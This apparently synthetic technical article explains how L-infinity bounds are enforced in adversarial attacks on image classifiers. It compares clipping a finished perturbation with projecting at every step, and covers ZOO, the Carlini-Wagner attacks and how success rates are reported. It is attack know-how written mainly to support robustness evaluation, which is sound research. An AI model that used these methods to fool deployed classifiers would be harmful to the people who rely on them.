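# Enforcing a Hard L-infinity Bound in Black-Box Attacks, and Why Some Attacks Never Meet It

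## What an L-infinity bound requires of an attack

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and carefully chosen pixel changes can often make them return a wrong label even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the search procedure that produces it an attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Defenders also use attacks, because running them is the usual way to estimate how robust a model is.

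A "small" change has to be defined by a number. Anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a bus, so an attack with no limit on the change should always reach 100% success, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers therefore fix a limit before they attack. An L-infinity bound limits how much any single pixel value may change. It is easy to check by subtracting one image from the other and finding the largest absolute difference. Meeting the bound is harder, especially for attacks that can only send images to a model and read its outputs.

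### Measuring the change

Write an image as a list of n pixel values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), each between 0 and 1. A grey image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three. The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image x′ and the clean one, value by value: δ = x′ − x. Two ways of measuring its size come up again and again:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
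- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The bound, written ε, is the largest L-infinity norm a perturbation may have. The images that satisfy it form a box around the clean image. Each pixel value can be anywhere from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ is its value in the clean image, regardless of the other pixel values. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary digital images.

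Goodfellow and colleagues justified measuring change this way by noting that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. This argument supports only a very small ε, and the bounds in common use are several times larger. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, could find no rigorous justification for the usual 0.03 and suspected that the choice was purely empirical. Evaluators can still use 0.03 as a fixed rule, as long as everyone applies the same bound.

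Two perturbations with the same L2 norm can differ in whether they satisfy an L-infinity bound. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.10 might change one pixel value by 0.10, or four values by 0.05 each. With ε = 0.05, the first breaks the bound and the second meets it exactly. Because the L2 norm combines changes across the image, an attack that reduces it may still leave one pixel value far outside its interval.

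Besides lying in the box, an altered image has to be an image, which means that every value stays between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues show that the two requirements merge into one interval per pixel value:

max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ)

With ε = 0.05, an attack can move a mid-grey pixel value of 0.5 by up to 0.05 in either direction. It can lower a nearly white value of 0.98 by up to 0.05 but raise it by only 0.02, because the valid range ends at 1.

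### What the attacker can read

A black-box attack can query the model and read its outputs, and nothing else. It has no access to the network's weights, nor to its gradient, the list of numbers that tells how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. (An attack with full access is a white-box attack.)

A score-based black-box attack receives the model's scores or probabilities for the classes after each query, while a label-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based, receives only the predicted label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes score-based attacks as generally the stronger of the two. If a change lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, a score-based attacker knows that the change helped, but a label-only attacker sees "cat" both times and learns almost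 nothing.

Every query uses resources, so both kinds of attack work under a query budget, the number of queries the attack may use on one image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting models against score-based attacks, defines a failed attack as one that uses up its queries without succeeding.

### Two problems that look like one

Attacks on a bounded model solve one of two optimisation problems. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) divides white-box attacks the same way, into "FixedBudget" and "MinNorm".

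A bounded attack keeps every candidate inside the box and looks for a misclassification there:

maximise loss(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every x′ᵢ between 0 and 1.

The loss measures how wrong the model is. One common form is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. It is negative while the model is right and positive once the attack has succeeded.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the closest misclassified image, with no fixed limit on distance during the search:

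minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to label(x′) ≠ true label and every x′ᵢ between 0 and 1.

Score-based and label-only attacks can differ in which requirement they treat as a hard constraint. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) writes the score-based problem with a penalty that is zero inside the box and infinite outside it, so no improvement in the loss can outweigh leaving the box. Its formula for label-only attacks makes misclassification the hard constraint and distance the quantity to minimize. An attack built on this formula can end at any distance and still satisfy every constraint.

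In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a score-based attack starts from an image that the model still classifies correctly and tries to cross the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes, without leaving the box. A label-only attack starts from a misclassified image, across that boundary, and works back toward the original image. The prototype is the Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). It draws every pixel value at random, repeating until the classifier mislabels the resulting noise, and then takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The method assumes that the attacker knows at least one misclassified image, "however large" the perturbation.

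Starting far away makes sense when only labels are available. Close to the clean image, the label is the same in nearly every direction, so it gives no guidance. Near the decision boundary, the label changes from one candidate to the next, and each query helps locate the boundary. The drawback is that nothing in the procedure refers to ε.

If both problems could be solved exactly, the choice between them would hardly matter. An in-bound adversarial example exists exactly when the smallest L-infinity distance to a misclassified image is ε or less, so knowing that distance would be enough to determine whether one exists for any bound. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give this as an advantage of their minimum-distance method, since one run yields a result for every threshold, while a bounded attack must be rerun for each.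 They also note that finding the true minimum is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Practical attacks are heuristics, and some "drastically overestimate" the distance.

This explains how a minimum-distance attack can succeed on every image and still miss the bound. The attack has a misclassified image from its first step and keeps one throughout, so it always ends with one. That image may lie outside the box because the search ran out of queries too early, got stuck near a distant part of the decision boundary, or reduced a distance other than L-infinity, as the Boundary Attack does with L2. Sometimes the box contains no misclassified image.

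Some papers combine the two problems. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) defines the adversary's goal as misclassification within a budget, such as an L-infinity constraint, but its formal objective is to minimise the distance to the decision boundary. Combining them is legitimate as long as someone compares the final distance with the budget.

### Clipping and scaling down

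Suppose, then, that an attack has finished with a perturbation whose largest entry exceeds ε. Two repairs suggest themselves.

Clipping cuts each change that exceeds the bound back to the bound and leaves the others alone:

clip(δ)ᵢ = max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

Scaling down multiplies the whole perturbation by one factor, chosen so that the largest entry just meets the bound:

scale(δ) = (ε / ‖δ‖∞) · δ

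Clipping projects a point onto the box, which means it returns the nearest point of the box in straight-line distance. Liang and colleagues prove that this remains true when the valid pixel range is added, and that clipping to the bound first or to the range first gives the same result. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) explains that the projection onto an L2 ball, the set of perturbations whose L2 norm stays under some radius, is a simple rescaling.

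Both repairs always produce an image that meets the bound. Neither uses the model's output, so the model may well classify the repaired image correctly again. "Nearest" here means nearest to the perturbation the attack had found, which does not indicate where the misclassified images are.

Bounded attacks also use clipping, but they clip during the search. In the general scheme that Javeri and colleagues describe, the attack takes a step, projects the result back to the permitted region, and continues from there. If clipping undoes some of the progress, the attack can detect this from its next queries and make up the loss with other pixel values. An attack that clips only once, after its last query, can't make this correction.

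Scaling down a perturbation to meet the bound can undo the attack. Many minimum-distance attacks finish by moving the altered image along the straight line towards the clean one until it is just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Scaling down moves the image further along that line, so it returns to the correct side unless the line crosses the boundary again.

### Four pixels

In a small example, an image has four pixel values, each 0.5, and the bound is ε = 0.05. A linear model adds up the four changes and switches its label when the sum exceeds a threshold. A minimum-distance attack stops at the perturbation (0.20, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), whose sum is 0.26.

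Clipping cuts the first entry to 0.05, and the sum falls to 0.11. Scaling multiplies all four entries by 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the three small changes shrink too, and the sum falls to 0.065. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for a linear model, the strongest perturbation under an L-infinity bound moves every value by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. This shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. All four weights here are 1, so the best perturbation is (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), and its sum is 0.20.

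| Perturbation | L-infinity norm | Sum of changes | Label changes at threshold 0.15 | Label changes at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found: (0.20, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.20 | 0.26 | yes | yes |
| Clipped: (0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.05 | 0.11 | no | no |
| Scaled down: (0.05, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.05 | 0.065 | no | no |
| Best in the box: (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.20 | yes | no |

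With the threshold at 0.15, both repairs fail because of the method, since the box does contain an adversarial example. The attack put most of its change into one pixel value and left 0.03 of the allowance unused in each of the other three. Clipping removed the excess from the first value but didn't use the allowance left in the others.

With the threshold at 0.25, no perturbation within the bound reaches it. Even the corner of the box nearest to the decision boundary falls short by 0.05, so a better attack would not help. Clipping and scaling fail exactly as they did before, so someone who saw only the clipped and scaled images could not tell this case from the previous one.

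For a linear model, the smallest L-infinity distance to the boundary is the gap to be closed divided by the sum of the absolute weights, a formula that Croce and Hein use as a local approximation for neural networks. A threshold of 0.15 gives 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375, which is inside the bound, and a threshold of 0.25 gives 0.0625, which is outside it. If the attack shrinks its perturbation along the line to the clean image until the sum just reaches 0.15, the largest entry is about 0.115, roughly three times the true minimum. More queries along that line would not reduce it further, so the attack has to change direction.

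Clipping kept more of the effect than scaling down did because every change in the example pushes the same way. If the three small entries are negative instead, the perturbation (0.20, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02) has a sum of 0.14. Scaling down leaves 0.035, while clipping leaves 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, which pushes slightly in the wrong direction. Clipping changes the proportions between the entries, and a perturbation's effect may depend on them.

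Real networks are not linear and have thousands of pixel values, so the arithmetic is less simple and an attack can waste much more of its allowance. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that in a linear model, the combined effect of changing values by ε grows in proportion to the number of values changed, while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. An attack that concentrates its changes on a few values loses most of that effect.

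### "None found" and "none exists"

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example within the bound does not show that none exists. In the example, one exists at one of the two thresholds but not at the other.

A single misclassified image inside the box proves that the model is vulnerable at that ε, however the attacker found it. An attack that returns a distance above ε does not show that the model is robust at ε, because that distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *Adversarial Frontiers* and add that high measured robustness may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

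Proving that the box contains no adversarial example requires a lower bound on the change needed to produce one. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) uses a theorem to obtain this lower bound and attacks to obtain upper bounds on the smallest change needed. If ε is below the guaranteed lower bound, the box contains no adversarial example. If ε is at or above a distance that some attack has reached in the L-infinity norm, the box contains one. If ε falls between the two values, the bounds don't settle whether the box contains one. The bounds coincide for the four-pixel model, but the gap can be wide for a large network. Croce and Hein considered exact methods to require too much computation for large, normally trained networks, and Carlini and colleagues note that a proof that no adversarial example exists usually covers only the specific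 images for which it was carried out.

The same distinction runs through the figures that papers report for whole sets of images. The misclassification rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack changes the label, whatever the size of the change. The in-bound success rate is the share for which it finds a misclassified image inside the box. Cinà and colleagues write the latter as a count:

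success rate at ε = (number of images with dₓ ≤ ε) / (number of images)

where dₓ is the size of the successful perturbation for image x, here its L-infinity norm. Suppose that a minimum-distance attack on 100 images returns a misclassified version of every one, and that 30 of these lie within the bound. Its misclassification rate is 100% and its in-bound success rate is 30%. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distances for unbounded attacks, or else state a threshold and count anything beyond it as a failure, since a success rate that ought to be 100% for any working attack carries no information about the model.

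The 30% rate means that at least 30 of the 100 images have an adversarial example within the bound. Some of the other 70 may have none, while for others the attack may have changed the wrong pixels, and the rate does not distinguish between these cases.

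## Clipping a finished perturbation: a 2026 comparison

On four pixels, clipping made an attack fail where a differently shaped perturbation would have succeeded. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured how often this happens on a real network. They ran two attacks under the same L-infinity bound, either clipping the perturbation after the attack finished or enforcing the bound at every step. One of the attacks succeeded on 3.83% of images when clipped at the end and on 91.94% when bounded at every step.

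The comparison was a side check in a study of a different question, so its setup has one more constraint than a plain L-infinity test.

### A total budget with a cap on top

The study is about attacks that work under an L1 budget. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values:

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|

A budget B limits this total but not how the attack distributes it. With B = 4, an attack could turn four pixel values from 0 to 1, or change 400 values by 0.01 each. Attacks designed for the L1 norm tend to make a few large changes. Shirian and colleagues wanted to know whether they need to, so they added a cap c on the change to any single pixel value:

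‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, and every xᵢ + δᵢ between 0 and 1.

The cap c is an L-infinity bound written with a different letter. At c = 1 it has no effect, because no pixel value can change by more than 1.

To keep a search within all these limits, they project each proposed perturbation v onto the permitted set. The result for each pixel value is

zᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), clipped to the interval from max(−c, −xᵢ) to min(c, 1 − xᵢ).

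The number λ shrinks every change by the same amount. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget B, λ is 0. Otherwise the procedure repeatedly halves the search interval for λ until the total equals B.

Suppose a search proposes the changes (0.20, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) to four mid-grey pixel values, with an L1 budget of B = 0.10 and a cap of c = 0.05 on each change. Clipping alone leaves a total of 0.14, which is over the budget. Projecting onto both constraints takes λ = 0.02 and gives (0.05, 0.04, 0.01, 0), which totals exactly 0.10. Projecting onto the L1 budget alone takes λ = 0.10 and gives (0.10, 0, 0, 0). Clipping this to the cap then gives (0.05, 0, 0, 0), which leaves half the budget unused.

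### Same limits, different timing

Shirian and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, that had no adversarial training. They used images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. From a fixed set of 5,000 images, they kept the 4,750 that the network classified correctly. The L1 budget was 4 and the cap was 16/255, about 0.063. An attack therefore has to change at least 64 of an image's 3,072 pixel values to use up its budget, and it can push only about 2% of them to the cap.

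*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduced APGD-L1, a bounded attack for the L1 norm. It steps along the gradient, projects the result back within the budget, and returns the highest-loss point it found. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN-L1, a minimum-distance attack. Both attacks ran for 100 steps. An attack succeeded on an image only if it changed the label and its perturbation met every limit.

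If a finished perturbation is already within the L1 budget, clipping can only lower its L1 norm, so λ is 0 and clipping is the exact projection. The two arms therefore apply the same operation to such perturbations and differ only in when they apply it, so the clipped arm did not suffer from a crude repair.

| Attack | No cap | Clipped afterwards | Cap enforced during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
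| APGD-L1 | 95.58% | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN-L1 | 95.96% | 3.83% | 91.94% |

The uncapped figures come from a companion run on the same images. Enforcing the cap during the search lowered them by about 3 points for APGD-L1 and 4 for FMN-L1, while clipping afterwards lowered them by about 49 and 92. The two ways of enforcing the cap differed by 45.49 points for APGD-L1 (95% interval 44.13 to 46.91) and 88.11 for FMN-L1 (87.20 to 88.99), far too much to be noise.

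These numbers also show that, for most of the images, the attack failed because of the method rather than the model. FMN-L1 succeeded on about 4,367 images with the cap enforced and on about 182 after clipping. On at least 4,185 images, a misclassified image existed within the limits, but the clipped attack did not produce one. An evaluator who saw only the clipped results might have called this network robust on 96% of the images, when it was vulnerable on at least 92% of them.

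The 8% of images on which the capped searches failed are harder to judge. When Shirian and colleagues gave APGD-L1 five random restarts instead of one, its capped success rose from 91.81% to 93.94% (the starting figure differs slightly because this was a separate run). FMN-L1 gained about a percentage point when run for 500 steps instead of 100. So the shorter searches had missed some of those images too, and the rest remain undecided.

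The choice of cap favors the searches that enforced it. Shirian and colleagues had tried a series of caps and picked, for each attack, the tightest at which it kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. They fixed the caps before comparing capped search with clipping, but they already knew that the searches succeeded nearly as often under those caps as without them. At 8/255, the more common L-infinity bound, the capped searches still succeeded on about 86% of the images, but Shirian and colleagues gave no clipped figures for that bound.

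### Where the discarded change could have gone

Shirian and colleagues argue that the gap arises because a search that meets the cap while running can move the excess change to other pixel values, whereas clipping a finished perturbation only discards the excess.

*Don't Waste the Noise*, an earlier paper by two of the same authors (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), explains that once a pixel value reaches its cap, the attack can't add more to it, so any remaining useful budget has to go to other values. The cap need not reduce the total budget the attack uses if enough values are still below the cap.

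For each successful capped perturbation from APGD-L1, Shirian and colleagues also ran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total change. In the median uncapped perturbation, the largest change was 0.306, nearly five times the cap. The cap spread the change over more pixel values. The effective number of changed values, computed as ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², had a median of 37 without the cap and 90 with it. This measure equals k when k values change by equal amounts. The uncapped attack succeeded on 99.29% of these images, so for most of them at least two quite different perturbations of the same total size fooled the network.

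Suppose a perturbation spreads a total change of 4 evenly over 37 pixel values, or about 0.108 each. Clipping each change to a cap of 0.063 leaves a total of about 2.3. The lost 1.7 could change about 27 more values by the full 0.063, but the attack has already finished and can't select them. Real perturbations are less even, with some changes far above the cap and others below it.

The same waste can occur on a smaller scale inside a search. Earlier L1 attacks projected onto the L1 budget and then clipped to the valid pixel range. Croce and Hein proved that this order never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and, under fairly weak conditions, uses strictly less. Switching to the exact projection improved the attacks in almost every case they plotted. The reverse order seems to do little harm. When Shirian and Vadaei compared it with the exact projection, success rates differed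 by at most 0.4 points on three datasets.

Projecting from far outside the limits can also work, as long as the search continues afterward. Croce and Hein got their best results by spending the first 30% of the steps within three times the permitted budget, the next 30% within twice the budget, and the last 40% within the budget, projecting at each change. They continued the search from the projected point, and even a few more steps were enough to beat the older attacks.

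### Why the minimum-distance attack may lose more

Clipping left APGD-L1 with about half of its successes and FMN-L1 with almost none. A likely reason is where each attack stops, though the experiment did not test this.

FMN adjusts its limit on the perturbation's size as it runs, tightening it while the current image is misclassified and loosening it a little when the correct label returns. Pintor and colleagues describe the result as an oscillation around the decision boundary that settles on an adversarial point on the boundary. A perturbation that ends there has almost no margin, so removing even a small useful part of it is likely to bring back the correct label. APGD-L1 keeps raising the loss within its budget after crossing the boundary. On many images it may end well past the boundary, where the perturbation can lose some of its effect and still cause a misclassification.

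A difference in shape could also contribute, if FMN-L1 puts more of its change above the cap. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare how far past the decision boundary each perturbation is before clipping, as measured by the model's scores. Shirian and colleagues recorded the size and spread of the perturbations but not this margin.

If the inference is right, it applies to many black-box attacks, since label-only methods usually also finish by closing in on the boundary. A minimum-distance attack can still meet an L-infinity bound if its search enforces the cap. FMN-L1 did as well as APGD-L1 when every candidate had to stay within the cap, even though it was still minimising the L1 norm.

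### Does projecting at every step hold a search back?

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether constant projection weakens an attack, as it could because each projection partly undoes the step before it. They used a plain L-infinity bound of 16/255. Their targets are models that keep updating themselves on the unlabelled images they receive. The attacker submits perturbed images that steer the update so that the model misclassifies other people's images that carry a chosen trigger pattern.

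Their proof that each step lowers the attack's loss covers only steps without projection, so they counted how often a projected step failed to lower it. Between 3.18% and 3.41% of projected steps failed, across five ways of updating the model. When they discarded those steps, the attack's success rate fell by at most 0.38 points. Some of the failures may have had other causes, such as a step that was too long, so these percentages are upper limits on the failures caused by projection. The task is very different from ordinary image attacks, but it uses the same clipping to the box.

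A cap can even make an attack succeed more often. On ViT-B/16, a larger network that classifies ImageNet photos, Shirian and colleagues found that APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search allows every perturbation that the capped search does, so it missed adversarial examples it could have found.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, however, warns that clipping may trap the optimisation in a flat region. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) therefore replaces clipping with a change of variables based on the tanh function, whose output always stays between two limits. Both methods enforce the bound during the search.

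### How far this carries over to black-box attacks

Both attacks in the clipping comparison use the model's gradient for all 3,072 pixel values at every step, so they can easily find other places to put the change that the cap removes. A black-box attack can also redistribute the change, but it has to find those places through queries. Some black-box attacks do keep every candidate inside the L-infinity box, but the 92% figure doesn't measure how many queries they would need.

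The attacks were also made for the L1 norm, which favours large changes to a few pixel values. An attack that minimises the L2 or L-infinity norm would usually produce a flatter perturbation, so clipping would remove less of it. The drop to 3.83% is therefore not an estimate of how clipping affects black-box attacks in general.

The successes of the capped searches would all count under a plain L-infinity bound of 16/255, because any perturbation that meets both limits meets that one. Without the L1 budget, a search would have more perturbations to choose from.

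Adversarially trained models could behave differently. On a network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, APGD-L1 kept less than 95% of its uncapped success even at a cap of 64/255, the loosest Shirian and colleagues tried. Such a network resists small changes spread over many pixel values, which are what redistribution produces. They did not repeat the clipping comparison on this network.

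Croce and Hein tested ZO-ADMM, a black-box attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, using their own L1 adaptation with a threshold of 12 and 5,000 queries per image. The attack usually found a misclassified image but could not shrink the perturbation below the threshold within the 5,000 queries. It reduced the network's accuracy only from 87.1% on clean images to 86.3%. With the same number of queries, a black-box attack that stayed within the L1 limit throughout reduced accuracy to 71.8%.

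## Penalising distance instead of bounding it: ZOO

ZO-ADMM is a zeroth-order attack, meaning that it estimates the model's gradient from its scores, without direct access to the gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early attack of this kind, named after "zeroth order optimization". ZOO penalises L2 distance from the original image but does not limit that distance or the change to any single pixel value.

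### How the attack works

ZOO is a black-box version of a white-box attack that Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published in 2017. Both attacks solve

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), subject to every xᵢ + δᵢ between 0 and 1.

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. The function f measures how far the attack is from success, and the constant c sets the trade-off between reducing f and keeping the perturbation small.

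Carlini and Wagner compute f from the network's raw internal scores. A black-box attacker sees only the output probabilities, so Chen and colleagues use their logarithms:

f(x′) = max(log p(true class) − log p(likeliest other class), 0)

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.09, f is log 10, or about 2.3. f falls to its minimum of 0 when another class becomes as probable as "cat". After that, the attack can only reduce the distance term, which pulls the image back towards the clean one. The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often gives almost all the probability to one class.

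To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner replace each one with

x′ᵢ = (tanh(wᵢ) + 1) / 2

and search over w. Any w then gives a pixel value between 0 and 1, so an ordinary optimiser can run without constraints. The substitution enforces the full pixel range and has nothing to do with ε, so a mid-grey value can still move all the way to black or white. Chen and colleagues dropped it for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because tanh is almost flat near pure black and white and their gradient estimates vanished there. They clipped to the valid range after each update instead.

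ZOO estimates the gradient from pairs of queries, one with a pixel value raised by h = 0.0001 and one with it lowered by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two results by 2h. Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet photos, has 268,203 input values, so one full gradient would need 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time, using Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each value. On ImageNet, it searches for a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image. For hard images, it moves on to finer grids and samples more often from regions where the perturbation is already large. This saves queries but may also concentrate the change in those regions.

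The remaining choice is c, which must be large enough to change the image's label but not so large that the attack moves the image further than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always did, but at a greater distance. They recommend the smallest c that succeeds, which brought the distance within 5% of the best they found in 70% of cases. ZOO starts at 0.01 and runs up to nine rounds of binary search. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues fixed c at 10 because the search would have needed too many queries.

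In untargeted tests, where any wrong label counts as success, ZOO changed the label of every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. The perturbations had average L2 norms of 1.50 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, close to the white-box attack's 1.48 and 0.18. On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images, with an average L2 norm about three times that of the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues did not report L-infinity norms.

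### What an L2 norm leaves open

ZOO's objective discourages large changes to individual pixel values, since doubling a change quadruples its penalty, but the attack will still make a large change wherever a pixel value has enough influence on the output.

For an image with n pixel values, the two norms satisfy

‖δ‖₂ / √n ≤ ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

A CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.20 can therefore have an L-infinity norm anywhere from 0.0036, if all 3,072 values change equally, to 0.20, if only one changes. The usual bound of 0.031 lies inside that range, so the number of ZOO's successes that would have met the bound can't be determined from its reported averages.

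The range is wider still for Chen and colleagues' hardest ImageNet case, in which ZOO made Inception-v3 label a bagel as a grand piano. The final L2 norm was 3.425. A perturbation with that norm would change each value by less than 0.007 if spread evenly, but it could also take 11 values from their minimum to their maximum.

The search on the bagel image also shows how a limited query budget can leave a large perturbation. Unlike the Boundary Attack, ZOO starts at the clean image and may never find a misclassified one. On the bagel, it first succeeded at iteration 15,227 of 20,000, which left about a quarter of the run for reducing the distance. Chen and colleagues observed that the distance usually grows until the first success. Adam then kept moving the image towards the wrong class, because its step sizes still reflected old gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore reset Adam at the first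 success, which lowered the final L2 norm from 3.479 to 3.425.

### The mismatch at a linear boundary

The choice of norm is the other source of excess, and more queries can't remove it. Suppose the label changes once w · δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ reaches b, and no pixel value is near either end of its range.

As in the four-pixel example, the smallest L-infinity norm that reaches the boundary is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁:

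b / ‖w‖₁.

The closest point in the L2 norm lies straight along w, at δ = b · w / ‖w‖₂². Its changes are proportional to the weights, so its L-infinity norm depends on the largest weight:

b · ‖w‖∞ / ‖w‖₂².

Suppose one of 100 pixel values has a weight of 10, the other 99 each have a weight of 1, and b = 5.45. Then ‖w‖₁ = 109 and ‖w‖₂² = 100 + 99 = 199. The smallest L-infinity norm is 5.45 / 109 = 0.05. The L2-closest point has an L-infinity norm of 54.5 / 199, or about 0.27. With ε = 0.05, the box contains an adversarial example, but a perfect L2 attack returns a perturbation more than five times too large.

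| Perturbation | Change to the value with weight 10 | Change to each other value | L2 norm | w · δ (5.45 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-closest | 0.274 | 0.027 | 0.386 | 5.45 |
| L2-closest, clipped | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.277 | 3.21 |
| L2-closest, scaled down | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 1.00 |
| L-infinity-closest | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 5.45 |

By its own measure the L2 attack is right, since 0.386 is less than 0.500. Neither repair rescues it under the L-infinity bound.

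Searching over c doesn't help either, because c changes only how far the perturbation goes along w, not how evenly the change is spread. With the loss max(b − w · δ, 0), the penalised objective has its minimum at δ = (c/2) · w as long as that point falls short of the boundary. Once c reaches 2b / ‖w‖₂², here about 0.055, the minimum is the L2-closest point on the boundary, and it stays there for any larger c.

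The size of the mismatch depends on the weights. The L2 solution's L-infinity norm is ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞ / ‖w‖₂² times the smallest possible. If all the weights have the same magnitude, this factor is 1 and the two solutions are the same. The factor is at most (√n + 1) / 2, which is 5.5 for 100 values, so the example is close to the worst case. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it can reach about 28. A real network is only roughly linear near an image, and its gradient there takes the place of w, so the factor will differ from image to image.

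### Aiming at the L-infinity norm

Carlini and Wagner tried replacing the squared L2 norm with ‖δ‖∞ and got very poor results, because the gradient of ‖δ‖∞ penalises only the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a step reduces the first change but does not stop the second from growing. The second may then become the larger and be penalised in turn, so the search oscillates.

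Their L-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution; otherwise it stops. Lowering τ from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions. If a value of c fails to produce an adversarial example, the attack doubles c and tries again.

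On undefended models with randomly chosen target labels, the attack succeeded on every image, and its perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. It is still a minimum-distance attack, since the search lowers τ as far as it can without a fixed bound ε. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful "no matter how much change was required", so their 100% success rate measures misclassification with no limit on distance.

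A version with a guaranteed bound comes from Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the manual for an open-source library of attacks and defences. They extend the tanh trick from the pixel range to the box. Let lᵢ = max(xᵢ − ε, 0) and uᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, 1) be the lowest and highest permitted values. The attack sets

x′ᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ) · (tanh(zᵢ) + 1) / 2

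and searches over z. Every z gives an image inside the box, so the distance term disappears and the attack minimises f alone. Nicolae and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner's original does not ensure the bound. The two attacks share a name, but one is a minimum-distance attack and the other a bounded attack, so an evaluator who reports a "Carlini–Wagner L-infinity" result has to specify the version. In the same release, the library's ZOO is a black-box version of the L2 attack. Nothing in ZOO's gradient estimation would prevent it from using the bounded substitution.

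A change of variables can also make a bounded search stronger. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) started with a black-box attack that clips after every estimated gradient step, which succeeded on 42.3% of images against one defended CIFAR-10 model. Moving the clipping inside the loss function, so that every query used a clipped image, raised the success rate to 54.7%, and adding a tanh substitution raised it to 83.3%. Their tanh covers the whole pixel range and clipping then enforces the box, so the gain may not carry over exactly to the library's version.

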